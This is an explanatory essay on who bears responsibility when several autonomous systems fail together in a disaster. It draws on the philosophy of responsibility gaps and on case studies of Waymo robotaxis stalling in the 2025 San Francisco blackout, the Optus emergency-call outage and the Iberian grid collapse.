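# Who is responsible when many autonomous systems fail together in a disaster?

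## What does it mean for autonomous systems to fail together, and what is being asked when we ask who is responsible?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses its surroundings and acts without a person approving each action. The term covers simple devices, such as a protective relay that opens a switch on a power line whenever the current passes a fixed limit, and sophisticated ones, such as a robotaxi, a driverless taxi that steers using a model its makers trained on recorded driving. Every such system has an operator, the company or public body that runs it and that other people can hold accountable.

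Modern cities run many of these systems side by side, but their makers mostly design and test them one at a time. This works well enough on ordinary days. An emergency can make the systems interact under conditions that nobody tested for, and together they can cause harm even when each works as designed. The Iberian blackout and the stalled robotaxis in San Francisco, both in 2025, are well-documented cases of many automatic systems failing together.

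A distribution shift is a change that takes a system outside the conditions for which it was designed, trained or tested. The term comes from machine learning, where the "distribution" is the spread of cases in the data a model learned from. For example, snow is a distribution shift for a driving model trained only on dry roads. Distribution shifts also affect systems that don't learn from data. If a routing system uses a table of travel times measured in normal traffic, an earthquake can make the table wrong within a minute. The error may not show in the output, because the software keeps producing routes that look like yesterday's.

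A disaster can change the conditions autonomous systems operate in twice, first through the earthquake or flood itself and then through the reactions of other systems. A car that stops in the road, for example, changes the conditions for every vehicle behind it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what can go wrong among interacting AI systems, accordingly groups distributional shift with feedback loops and chaos.

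An emergent failure arises from the way systems interact, and tests of each system alone would not reveal it. Hammond and colleagues criticize developers for building and testing AI systems in isolation when those systems will soon interact, and warn that errors which are tolerable in one system may compound in a network. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) write in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, that such failures "do not decompose across individual agents". Finding no fault in any single agent therefore reveals little about the group. The study covers only agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, but its point about interaction seems to apply to other machines too, such as relays. Many of the failures it examines start inside one agent and spread, so a failure that involves several systems is not always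 emergent.

### Ways of failing together

The simplest way for many systems to fail together is through a shared design, supplier or dependency, which engineers call a common-cause failure. For example, every lift in a city might stop in the same minute because the manufacturer sent them all the same faulty update. The usual protection against breakdowns is to keep a spare, but that doesn't help if the spare has the same fault. Reid and colleagues point out that operators can start any number of AI agents from a single specification, so the same flaw appears in all of them. Employees who think independently don't share flaws in this way.

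In a cascade, each failure makes the next more likely, so units can fail together even if they share nothing but a connection. For example, when one power line overloads and disconnects, its current moves to neighbouring lines, which then overload too. A person who interrupted the sequence early would prevent the later failures, but automatic systems may complete it before anyone has understood the first alarm.

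Two controllers can also work against each other when neither is faulty. Suppose a fire alarm system unlocks a building's doors so that people can get out, and the security system, having lost its network connection, locks them again to keep intruders out. Hammond and colleagues reserve the word "conflict" for agents with different goals and use "miscoordination" when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. The difference matters to engineers because giving both systems the same goal would fix conflict but not miscoordination.

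Feedback arises when systems react to each other's reactions. For example, trading programs sell because a price is falling, and their sales push it lower. No single sale looks unreasonable on its own.

The last way systems fail together is by exhausting a shared resource that is sufficient only as long as they don't all need it at once. Often this resource is human attention. A company might employ ten people to help a thousand delivery robots out of trouble, which is enough when a handful of robots are stuck but not when a flood strands them all. Reid and colleagues describe the same problem in supervising AI agents, where arrangements that assume referrals will come at a human pace are overwhelmed when the agents act faster than reviewers can read.

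Real disasters mix these patterns. A shared fault can strand a fleet, which can use up the available helpers, and the shortage can set off a cascade. Telling the patterns apart is still useful because they point investigators to different people. A common cause points to the shared supplier, while a shortage of helpers points to whoever decided how many to employ. It is harder to assign responsibility for feedback, since every participant may have responded sensibly to what the others were doing.

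### An ambulance after an earthquake

This invented case uses simple numbers so that we can ask exact questions. An earthquake strikes a city, and an ambulance sets out on an emergency call. The patient will die if the ambulance is delayed by 15 minutes or more, and will otherwise survive. Three autonomous systems, each with a different operator, delay the ambulance.

| System | How it works | What happens after the earthquake | Delay to the ambulance |
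|---|---|---|---|
| Grid controller | Fixed rules | It cuts power to a district, and the traffic signals go dark | 6 minutes |
| Robotaxi fleet | A learned driving model | The cars stop in the road | 9 minutes |
| Dispatch system | A route search over stored travel times | It picks a route from travel times that predate the earthquake | 8 minutes |

The patient dies.

Each system met its own specification. The controller disconnected what its settings required. The cars stopped, which was their fallback behaviour, the action a system takes when it cannot continue normally. The dispatch system returned the fastest route according to the travel times it had. The delays added up but were otherwise independent. The cars would have stopped even if the signals had been lit, and the dispatch system would have picked the same route even if the road had been empty.

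### Four questions in one

Somebody who asks who is responsible for this death may want to know any of four things.

One question is who contributed to the disaster. Causal responsibility carries no criticism. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck, without any carelessness. The driver caused the death, but nobody thinks he did wrong. For a single machine, finding the contributor is largely a matter of keeping good records, as Reid and colleagues remark, but a group of machines may have no single point of failure. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, distinguishes being one causal factor among many from being cited as "the cause". Singling out one factor usually depends on a judgement about what people ought to have done, so a headline that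 names "the cause" of a disaster often implies a partial judgement about fault. When several delays overlap, it is hard to decide what counts as a contribution, and lawyers and philosophers have competing tests for it.

Fault means falling short of the care or the rule that applied. There could be fault in the ambulance case even though all three systems met their specifications, because people wrote those specifications and may have done so carelessly. The fact that the dispatch software worked as specified doesn't settle whether the people who specified it, or its operator, were careless to let it rely on old travel times in a city with earthquakes.

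Moral blame requires more than fault. In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) give three conditions that they say are widely accepted, though philosophers dispute the details. A candidate for blame must be a moral agent, able to respond to moral reasons; must have performed the action or caused the consequence; and must have known, or should have known, that it was wrong. Even then, an excuse may cancel the blame. A technician who skips an inspection because a supervisor has falsely assured her that a colleague did it has broken the rule, but few people would blame her much. Most philosophers hold that present machines fail the first condition, which leaves people, and perhaps organisations, as the only candidates.

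Liability is a legal duty to compensate, and it doesn't always coincide with the kinds of responsibility described above. Under strict liability, someone can have to pay even if they took every precaution. Thompson observes that courts can also fine an organisation whether or not organisations can be morally guilty. The patient's family might therefore receive full compensation from an operator whom nobody blames. They might also be able to name a blameworthy engineer but receive nothing.

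### Too many people to blame, or nobody

The moral question is hard to answer even when it is kept apart from the other three, partly because of the number of contributors. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), Thompson argued that it is difficult to ascribe moral responsibility to any one official of a modern state because so many officials contribute to its decisions in so many ways. He called this the problem of many hands. In 2017, he explained why the two obvious solutions fail. Sanctions on individuals tend to fall on people who could not have prevented the outcome, and holding only the organisation responsible treats all its members as equally guilty or equally innocent, whatever each of them did.

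Thompson nevertheless thinks that individuals escape responsibility too often. He rejects, for example, an official's excuse that somebody else would have done the same thing in his place. The replacement could make the same excuse, and if it succeeded every time, nobody would be responsible. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, go further and call it "too quick" to conclude from such cases that individual responsibility falls short at all. Thompson himself concedes that after an oil spill or a financial crisis, one can blame every person who deserves it and still find that the damage exceeds the sum of what they did.

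The people he describes mostly work inside one government or company, where someone at the top could in principle reorganise the work. The three operators in the ambulance case have no common management. Reid and colleagues see this as the main new difficulty when AI agents from different organisations interact, because failures can then emerge that no single organisation's controls can address.

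When responsibility is hard to assign, people tend to blame whoever was closest to the failure. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the title phrase for a person who had limited control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Maintenance workers accidentally choked off part of the cooling system. The reactor shut down automatically, as planned, but a relief valve stuck open and drained cooling water. The backup pipes delivered none because a worker had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed this. The operators had to infer the water level from a tank, which led them to conclude wrongly that there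 was too much water, and they switched off the remaining pumps. More than a third of the core melted. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times attributed the accident primarily to human error in a front-page headline.

Elish does not deny that the operators made matters worse, but she objects that the control room's designers, and the managers who had tolerated a clogging pipe for weeks, were left out of the story. Her evidence is a close reading of a few famous accidents and their press coverage, so it shows that the pattern occurs but not how common it is. In the ambulance case, the driver would be the most likely crumple zone if she followed the route on her screen.

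Andreas Matthias feared the opposite outcome, in which nobody can properly be blamed. He named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). His argument starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires that they know the relevant facts and can choose among alternatives. If an ordinary machine behaves as its operating manual describes, the person using it is responsible for the results. If it does not, the manufacturer is. This division does not work for learning machines because their rules change while they are running. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that records how hard each kind of terrain was to cross, uses those records to steer, and falls into a hole. The technician on Earth gave no command that led there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the fatal decision was based on experience the rover gathered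 on Mars. Nobody had enough control to be justly held responsible, yet Matthias did not think society could give up such machines.

The argument applies to only part of the ambulance case, because only the robotaxis learned anything; an engineer could print out every rule in the grid controller. Matthias also treats moral and legal responsibility together for most of the paper, and so moves from claiming that manufacturers lack control to claiming that they cannot be liable. Strict liability shows that the second claim does not follow from the first. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, doubts that AI has produced a separate problem, arguing that the supposed gap is either the problem of many hands or, for those who accept that groups can be responsible as groups, a question about collective agency.

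In the debate since then, *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) identifies fatalists, who hold that nothing can close the gap, and deflationists, who hold that existing institutions can cope with whatever uncertainty remains. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks give the most thorough argument that there are no responsibility gaps. They define a gap as a case in which blame is fitting for something an artificial agent did, yet no human can be blamed for it. They argue that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it, and that there can be no reason to do the impossible, so the definition contradicts itself. The argument is valid but not very persuasive, because it depends on a particular use of "fitting". A believer in gaps can answer that anger at a death may be fitting even when no one deserves it.

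In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) also give an argument that does not depend on terminology. If nobody could reasonably have prevented the harm, it was an accident and no blame is missing. If somebody could have, that person is indirectly to blame, much as a drunk driver is to blame for having got into the car. The candidates they list are designers, engineers, software developers, manufacturers and regulators. The impression of a gap comes partly from asking how much blame a human being would deserve for the same act. On their view, a machine without moral agency is better compared with a young child, whom nobody blames either.

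This argument is convincing for one machine with one set of makers, but less so when there are three operators. If every engineer took proper care over their own system but nobody had the job of examining the three together, the death counts as an accident under this argument, even though it resulted from arrangements that people made and could have made differently. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the real danger is a "control gap", where the control an agent has falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. They hold that the agent or the people behind it have a duty to close such gaps. But when the gap lies in how three companies' systems combine, their account does not by itself settle which company had to act.

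Others think that dismissing the gap overlooks what people want after a disaster. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) count missing blame as one of several gaps. Another arises when citizens cannot get an explanation from the public bodies that use these systems. Kiener's account centres on explanation. He proposes that people are answerable for a harm, even without fault, if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. The blameless lorry driver owes the child's parents an account of what happened, and it would be callous of him to walk away. By this standard, the ambulance case has plenty of responsible people. Engineers, testers and managers at all three operators may owe the family an answer, and regulators may too.

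The difficulty is then that too many people are responsible. Holding all of these people to account is impracticable, and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. Kiener sees one solution in people voluntarily taking responsibility. An operator that comes forward gives the family permission to hold it answerable, so nobody has to single it out.

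## What happens when robotaxis, navigation apps and emergency call systems meet a disaster?

The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025 closely resembled the hypothetical ambulance case. A power failure knocked out traffic signals, robotaxis stopped in the road, and one of them delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Waymo, a sister company of Google, owned the robotaxis, and Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the regional utility, ran the grid. California regulates both companies, so the city could ask them to make changes but could rarely order them to.

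Most of the detail comes from two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi passenger services. Waymo (2026) submitted one in January. SFMTA submitted the other, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), in February, jointly with the city's fire, police and emergency management departments. The commission was considering new rules for robotaxis at the time, so both sides had something to gain from their version of events.

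### The afternoon and evening of 20 December

The fire broke out at a PG&E substation shortly after 1 p.m., according to the PG&E executive quoted in KTVU's *San Francisco power outage*. The outage peaked about three hours later because PG&E shut off more power to make the site safe for firefighters. At its height nearly a third of the city had no electricity.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Shortly after 1 p.m. | Fire breaks out at the substation |
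| 2:20 p.m. | The first fire crew arrives there and finds a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| About 4 p.m. | The outage peaks |
| About 5 p.m. | Waymo's cars start asking for help far more often than usual |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out for Natoma and 7th streets, and a stalled Waymo car stops it on the way |
| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for a burning building near Grant Avenue, where a Waymo car blocks one of their units |
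| 5:46 p.m. | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive about the blocked fire truck |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives its largest number of reports about stuck robotaxis |

Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. A car may also ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and it waits until somebody answers. The assistant, an employee who may be thousands of miles away, advises the car but doesn't steer it. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a blog post Waymo published three days after the blackout, explains that the company introduced this check as a precaution in its early days and that it had worked in smaller outages. By Waymo's account, the check also worked for the first few hours on 20 December. Then requests came in faster than the staff could answer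 them, and some cars were left waiting at dark junctions.

A queue like this keeps growing for as long as requests arrive faster than people can deal with them, even if the difference is small. Suppose the assistants can answer 100 requests a minute and 110 arrive. After an hour 600 requests are waiting, and a car that asks now will wait six minutes. (These numbers are invented; Waymo has not published the real ones.)

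Some of the stalled robotaxis then blocked others, as Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, noticed from pictures in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. He suggested that clearing such a jam could mean freeing particular cars first, which is hard if the software and the assistants treat every car as a separate case. He also suspected that poor methods of sorting and assigning requests could lengthen delays beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause. Smith said he was speculating, but Waymo acknowledged in its filing that congestion may have caused some of the stops it counted.

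Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that other experts first suspected the blackout had cut the cars' mobile connection. Waymo's explanation points to a backlog instead. The two problems need different remedies, because hiring more assistants would shorten a backlog but wouldn't help a car that can't reach them.

Waymo's explanation also doesn't account for events earlier that afternoon. The company says requests surged at about 5 p.m. and reports no notable trouble at dark signals before then. Yet a Waymo car was already in the firefighters' way at 2:20 p.m., and the city's emergency dispatchers began calling the company's hotline at around 3 p.m. The car at the substation probably stopped for some reason other than the evening's backlog of requests.

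It is also debatable whether a car that stops in a traffic lane has worked as designed. Engineers classify automated cars by how much they rely on people. A level 4 car must be able to reach a safe state without human help, while a level 3 car needs a person ready to take over. Smith says that a car that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3. On that view, the stalled cars' fallback behaviour was inadequate, and Waymo cannot defend it merely by calling it cautious.

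### Counting the damage

Waymo's filing shows that 829 of its cars spent some time in the blacked-out area between noon and 11 p.m. Together they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which the car could not proceed without outside help, or about two stops per car. The best-known figure from the blackout, more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, is wrong because it counts these stops as cars. It appears in the summary of the city's Board of Supervisors hearing on 2 March 2026 by SFCTA, the county transportation authority, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) repeats it.

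In over 96% of these cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. According to SFCTA, someone had to retrieve a car at least 63 times. Waymo cautions that not all stops were related to dark signals, since some cars may have been waiting behind another stopped vehicle. It also says that some of the retrieved cars had parked out of the way of traffic.

The company emphasises that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. This shows that most crossings went well enough, but it can't be combined with the 1,593 stops to calculate a failure rate, because a car that blocked a junction for ten minutes and then drove through may appear in both counts.

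Three incidents recorded by the fire department show the harm to emergency services most clearly. At the substation, firefighters had to move the Waymo car before more engines could get in. In the second, staff first asked Waymo's hotline to move the car that had stopped the ambulance at 5:28 p.m., and called again at 5:55 p.m. to ask when help would come. The city's filing gives no outcome for the patient. In the third, the city had sent robotaxi companies two messages telling them to avoid the area around the Grant Avenue fire. A dispatcher who called about the car blocking the street was still on hold 21 minutes after the first message.

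Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline and spent two hours and 36 minutes on them, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The hotline was meant to let responders get a stuck car moved quickly, but both it and the remote assistants were overloaded that evening. The mayor's text messages to the chief executive worked better. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026) describes the mayor sending the locations of stranded cars for about three hours.

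The city found 42 separate reports of trouble with robotaxis between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 involved Waymo cars blocking public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. The city believes its staff left many incidents unrecorded because they were busy. First responders recorded moving stuck cars at least four times, but Waymo knew of only two.

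None of this measures how much the robotaxis added to the disaster. Emergency calls rose by about 40% over an average day, and the large majority had nothing to do with robotaxis. City officials concede that they cannot easily separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the blackout. They told the commission that preparing for the next emergency mattered more than "precise attribution". That priority is sensible for a city planning for earthquakes, but it doesn't help a patient who wants to know whose delay harmed them.

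### What each side wanted from the others

In its blog post, Waymo blamed the gridlock mainly on the scale of the outage and the number of dark signals, which put most of the responsibility on the utility, PG&E. In its filing, Waymo called the evening a "novel challenge". The company also relied on PG&E for information. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo decided to pull its cars off the streets around the time PG&E's estimates of when power would return turned out to be too optimistic. PG&E executives reportedly said that an AI tool had produced inaccurate estimates, though this comes only from a short summary by Particle News. If both accounts are right, the AI tool's errors may have helped keep Waymo's cars on the road.

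The city complained about both companies. City Attorney David Chiu said that PG&E knew of damaged equipment at the substation and failed to deal with it adequately (SFist, 2026). PG&E replied that it had seen no warning signs of an imminent fire. Exponent, the engineering firm PG&E hired to find the cause, blamed a combination of factors. According to KTVU's *PG&E: Multiple factors led to massive San Francisco outage*, the building's open design let in humid air, and moisture condensed on an insulating board touching part of a circuit breaker. The utilities commission also found that PG&E hadn't followed the recommendations for structural improvements it drew up after a 1996 fire at the same substation (Local News Matters, 2026).

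The city wanted Waymo to provide a direct line that somebody answers and cars that responders don't have to move themselves. Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's emergency management department, objected to her colleagues becoming "default roadside assistance". The city also asked the state to make robotaxi companies write emergency plans, consult local agencies about them, test them in joint exercises and revise them as fleets grow. It had already had trouble with the hotline six months before the blackout. On 8 June 2025, dispatchers called it five times in one afternoon without getting an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text.

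At the March hearing Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response, said that the company "takes full responsibility for the communication gaps that occurred that evening". Kiener recommends this sort of voluntary step when too many people are answerable to single one out. But Cooper's statement covers the slow telephone calls and not the decision to run a large fleet whose cars might all request help at once. He said Waymo had not stopped the service sooner because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations safely. He would not commit the company to feeding the city's "avoid the area" messages directly into its software. In its January filing Waymo had already argued that the blackout raised no safety issue for the commission's new rules to address.

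Waymo staff now get an alert when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly increase, and they can mark a region as blacked out so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. These changes should help in another power cut, but it is less clear that they would help in an earthquake, when cars may also meet rubble, broken roads and crowds.

Waymo has still not disclosed some of the information an investigator would need. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that the company's representative, citing trade secrets, declined to tell a commission hearing on 9 January how many cars had stalled. Three weeks later Waymo voluntarily released the number of stops but reserved the right to withhold such data in future. In March it still declined to tell the supervisors how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, how many remote operators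 it had per car, or when it would have more capacity.

KQED reported that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country, or one for every 43 cars, but did not report how many were working when the requests surged. The commission receives detailed reports on stops, but the city can't see them because Waymo claims they are confidential. Working out whether a robotaxi or the general gridlock delayed a particular ambulance would require knowing where each car stood and for how long.

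### New rules for robotaxis and first responders

California passed a law that addressed the hotline, Assembly Bill 1777, in 2024, but companies had until July 2026 to comply, so its main duties did not yet apply on the night of the blackout. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the detailed regulations in April. Companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds. When an emergency official declares an area off limits, companies have two minutes to direct their fleets to leave or avoid it. Police can issue a notice to a company when one of its cars breaks a traffic rule, and the DMV can limit the size of a fleet or where it may drive.

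The two-minute rule would have applied to the Grant Avenue fire but might not have cleared the street. Even if a company sends the instruction to leave within two minutes, a car may be boxed in, or may not move until a person confirms the way is safe.

A second law, Senate Bill 1246, responds more directly to what happened in December. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2028. Its full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), requires companies to have enough remote staff to respond immediately to every request and to send technicians at once to cars that are stuck and obstructing traffic. If a failure of shared software, communications or other common systems immobilises a substantial number of one company's cars in a locality, the company must immediately tell local authorities where those cars are.

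City and county lawyers can sue for penalties of up to $5,000 for each failure to meet the technician and notification duties. They can also seek up to $10,000 for each car that interferes with emergency operations for more than 30 minutes. The 30 minutes begin when an official asks for a technician, which may be well after the car stops. In the ambulance case, the city first asked Waymo to move the car at 5:28 p.m. and was still asking 27 minutes later, at 5:55 p.m. The ambulance was 40 minutes late, but the larger penalty would not have applied unless the car stayed for at least a few more minutes.

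There are other limits. A court may take into account circumstances beyond the company's reasonable control, which would probably include a citywide blackout. The duty to respond immediately doesn't apply if a wider telecommunications failure has cut a car's connection, as is likely in a serious earthquake. Any penalty goes to the city or county, so a patient harmed by the delay would need to bring a separate claim. The provision on mass failures covers one company's fleet at a time and doesn't require anyone to examine how two fleets, or a fleet and the electricity grid, might fail together.

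Federal regulators have so far relied on pressure. In a letter to driverless car developers dated 8 July 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026) described "a clear pattern" of cars driving into emergency scenes and blocking ambulances and firefighters. It called the inability to handle such scenes a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the excuse that they are rare. The agency demanded that developers focus on the problem, summoned them to meetings by the end of the month and threatened to use its enforcement powers, but the letter set no standard and imposed no fine. Later that month, Kevin Mullin, a congressman from the San Francisco area, introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, which would create national standards, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

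On 1 March 2026 a Waymo car blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin. After this and other incidents, Texas introduced rules that require robotaxi fleets to have a licence and a plan for emergencies, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

### Navigation apps in a wildfire

People using navigation apps still drive their own cars, but thousands of them may take directions from the same software. During the wildfires around Los Angeles in December 2017, police asked drivers to stop relying on these apps, which were directing some of them towards burning neighbourhoods. The apps favoured roads with little traffic, and the streets people had fled were empty. Software with traffic data but no fire data will treat such a street as a good route until somebody enters a closure.

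Even with good information about the fire, a navigation app can slow an evacuation by sending too many drivers down the same road. If 2,000 cars are leaving a valley by two roads that can each carry 1,000 cars an hour, sending everyone down the slightly shorter road takes two hours to get the last car out, while dividing them evenly takes one. An app that reacts to the first jam by sending everybody to the other road may only move the jam, which transport researchers call overreaction. In simulations of ordinary traffic, live advice tends to help when a minority of drivers follow it, but the benefit can shrink or reverse as more of them do. Software can avoid this by predicting the effect of its own advice and spreading drivers out, but some drivers must then accept a slower road for the sake of the rest.

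The evidence from actual evacuations is mostly anecdotal, so it's hard to say how often navigation apps have slowed one. When they do, it's hard to trace the fault to any single piece of advice. In the valley, for example, each driver received the route that was fastest when they asked for it.

### The Optus emergency-call failure

On 18 September 2025 the Australian mobile operator Optus upgraded a firewall, and many of its customers could no longer reach Triple Zero, the national emergency number. The failure affected South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and part of New South Wales and lasted more than half a day. Hundreds of emergency calls failed, and reports linked at least two deaths to the outage.

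As a safeguard, a phone in Australia that cannot find its own operator's network can make an emergency call over a competitor's. But Optus's towers were still transmitting and ordinary calls still worked, so phones generally stayed connected to Optus and kept trying to place emergency calls through it. If the towers had stopped transmitting, many phones would have switched to another network and the calls might have gone through. In this respect, the partial failure was more dangerous than a complete one. It was also harder for Optus to notice, because most of its traffic looked normal.

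Kerry Schott, who led an independent review for Optus, found that both the company and its contractor Nokia made mistakes in planning and carrying out the upgrade. Engineers had not diverted emergency calls before working on the equipment. Schott also criticised how long Optus took to recognise the problem, even though customers had phoned to report that they couldn't get through. Fault is much easier to assign here than in San Francisco, because the trouble started with one botched piece of maintenance. But the safeguard that should have contained it depended on other companies' phones and competitors' networks.

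## How did the Iberian grid collapse in 2025, and who has been made to answer for it?

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost electricity. The final collapse took less than half a minute. Portugal regained power shortly after midnight and Spain at 4 a.m., according to Bayern Innovativ's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*. It was Europe's most severe blackout in more than 20 years, and the first caused by excessive voltage.

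As in San Francisco, many systems with different owners failed together, but the Iberian ones were much simpler than robotaxis. Most were fixed controllers, such as protective relays. AI plays no part in the investigators' account, and people operated some of the most important equipment by hand. Spanish rules covered much of this equipment, so whether a machine contributed to the blackout and whether its owner broke a rule are separate questions.

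Red Eléctrica runs Spain's transmission grid, the network of high-voltage lines that carries power across the country. Its regulator is the CNMC, the National Commission on Markets and Competition. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission companies, convened 49 experts to carry out the main technical investigation. Their *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), published in March, sets out the sequence of events and the causes. Engineers from Austria and Hungary, which the blackout didn't reach, led the panel. But ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* lists one member from Red Eléctrica and three from the CNMC, which opened a case against Red Eléctrica four weeks after the report came out. The panel needed both organisations' knowledge, but both also had an interest in how it described the causes.

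### Why high voltage can feed itself

Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current through a wire. Too little makes motors stall, and too much can break down insulation. Power plants therefore have relays that disconnect them from the grid when the voltage passes a limit. Spain's largest transmission lines run at a nominal 400 kilovolts (kV).

Grids use alternating current, which swings back and forth 50 times a second. Motors, transformers and power lines take in some energy during one part of each swing and return it during another. Engineers call this flow reactive power and measure it in megavars (Mvar). Active power, measured in megawatts (MW), does the useful work, such as lighting lamps. Reactive power strongly affects voltage, which rises wherever equipment produces more reactive power than other equipment absorbs. Reactive power is hard to send over long distances, so a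 grid needs machines that can absorb it close to where the excess is.

A power line produces reactive power in proportion to the square of its voltage and absorbs it in proportion to the square of its current. A heavily loaded line therefore absorbs more than it produces, while a very lightly loaded one produces more than it absorbs. This is why voltage tends to rise when lines carry less power. That rise can cause a further rise, because a 5% increase in voltage makes a line produce about 10% more reactive power.

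Conventional power plants, such as gas, nuclear and hydroelectric stations, can hold the voltage down by absorbing more reactive power as it rises. Grid companies also install shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power whenever switched on. Modern wind and solar plants could help too, but many in Spain ran at a fixed power factor, so their reactive power stayed in a constant ratio to their active power regardless of the voltage.

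A plant producing P megawatts at a power factor of cos φ absorbs P × tan φ megavars. Suppose a solar plant holds its power factor at 0.98, for which tan φ is about 0.2. At 100 MW it absorbs about 20 Mvar. If its output drops to 50 MW, it absorbs only about 10 Mvar, and the voltage nearby rises. A plant that controlled voltage would respond by absorbing more.

### From the first swings to the collapse

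The voltage began to vary noticeably at 10:30 that morning. Around midday the grid also began to oscillate, with power surging back and forth between regions. Red Eléctrica (2026), summarising the panel's findings, says a power plant in the province of Badajoz forced one critical oscillation on the grid, which may have set off another between different areas of the European network.

Staff at Red Eléctrica and its French counterpart followed their agreed protocol for oscillations, and the oscillations died down. But the measures left transmission lines carrying less power, and the voltage rose, though it stayed within the permitted range. Staff had also disconnected shunt reactors to raise the voltage when it dipped during the oscillations. At 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use. Staff had to switch reactors by hand and had no time to connect the rest.

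The panel says the protocol succeeded in damping the oscillations. But EPRI, an American research institute for the electricity industry, points out that they kept returning that morning and concludes that the measures suppressed them without removing their cause. Both can be right. In either case, the response to one danger reduced the safety margin against another, even though everyone followed the agreed procedure.

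Small solar installations, many on the roofs of houses, were also disconnecting. The panel had to estimate how many, partly from the records of one manufacturer of inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid. Homes that lost their own solar supply drew more power from the local network. This changed the flows on the transmission grid and left some lines carrying less power, which raised the voltage further.

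Then larger plants began to disconnect, or "trip".

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A generator's transformer trips, and 355 MW of wind and solar power disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar power disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW of wind and solar power disconnects in Segovia, Huelva, Badajoz, Seville and Cáceres |
| 12:33:19 | The frequency falls, and Spain and Portugal lose step with the rest of the European grid |
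| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco disconnect |

The three groups of trips removed 2,010 MW in 20 seconds, about 8% of the 25,638 MW that Spain was using, according to Digital Substation. Losing this generation mattered less than losing the plants' ability to absorb reactive power. As each plant disconnected, it stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose at the remaining plants and more of them disconnected.

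The grid collapsed in a cascade while its lines were carrying too little power, unlike the more familiar kind of cascade in which overloaded lines fail one after another. A relay that disconnects a plant protects that plant's equipment but makes the voltage worse for neighbouring plants. Testing one relay on a workbench would not reveal the effect on other plants.

Both countries had automatic defences. When power plants disconnect from a grid, its frequency falls, and a system called load shedding cuts off groups of customers so that the remaining plants can meet demand. Load shedding worked as designed on 28 April but couldn't stop the collapse, because engineers had designed it for a shortage of power. Cutting off customers reduces the load on the lines even further, which tends to raise the voltage. The defence plans weren't designed for this kind of blackout, and the panel recommended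 rebuilding them to deal with fast changes in voltage.

### Which machines kept to the rules?

Load shedding followed its rules, and as far as the panel's findings show, the renewable plants on a fixed power factor did too. The panel still counts those plants' lack of response to voltage among the causes. *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*, from heise online, explains that one of the panel's recommendations is for solar plants to help control voltage in future.

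The conventional plants had a worse record. A Spanish rule, P.O. 7.4, required them to keep their reactive power in line with a reference value at least 75% of the time. According to Power Magazine, several large generators fell short, and in several cases their settings seemed to be the manufacturer's defaults. The panel added that some plants might have had exemptions.

The rule was also weak. It did not specify how a plant should respond when the voltage changed quickly, and a plant that missed the target lost no money. A plant had to meet its target only 75% of the time, so it could still comply while missing it for 15 minutes in every hour, and the trips and the collapse took less than a minute. Red Eléctrica's staff could not see the problem developing because, pv magazine reports, they had no live display of the difference between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators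 were supplying.

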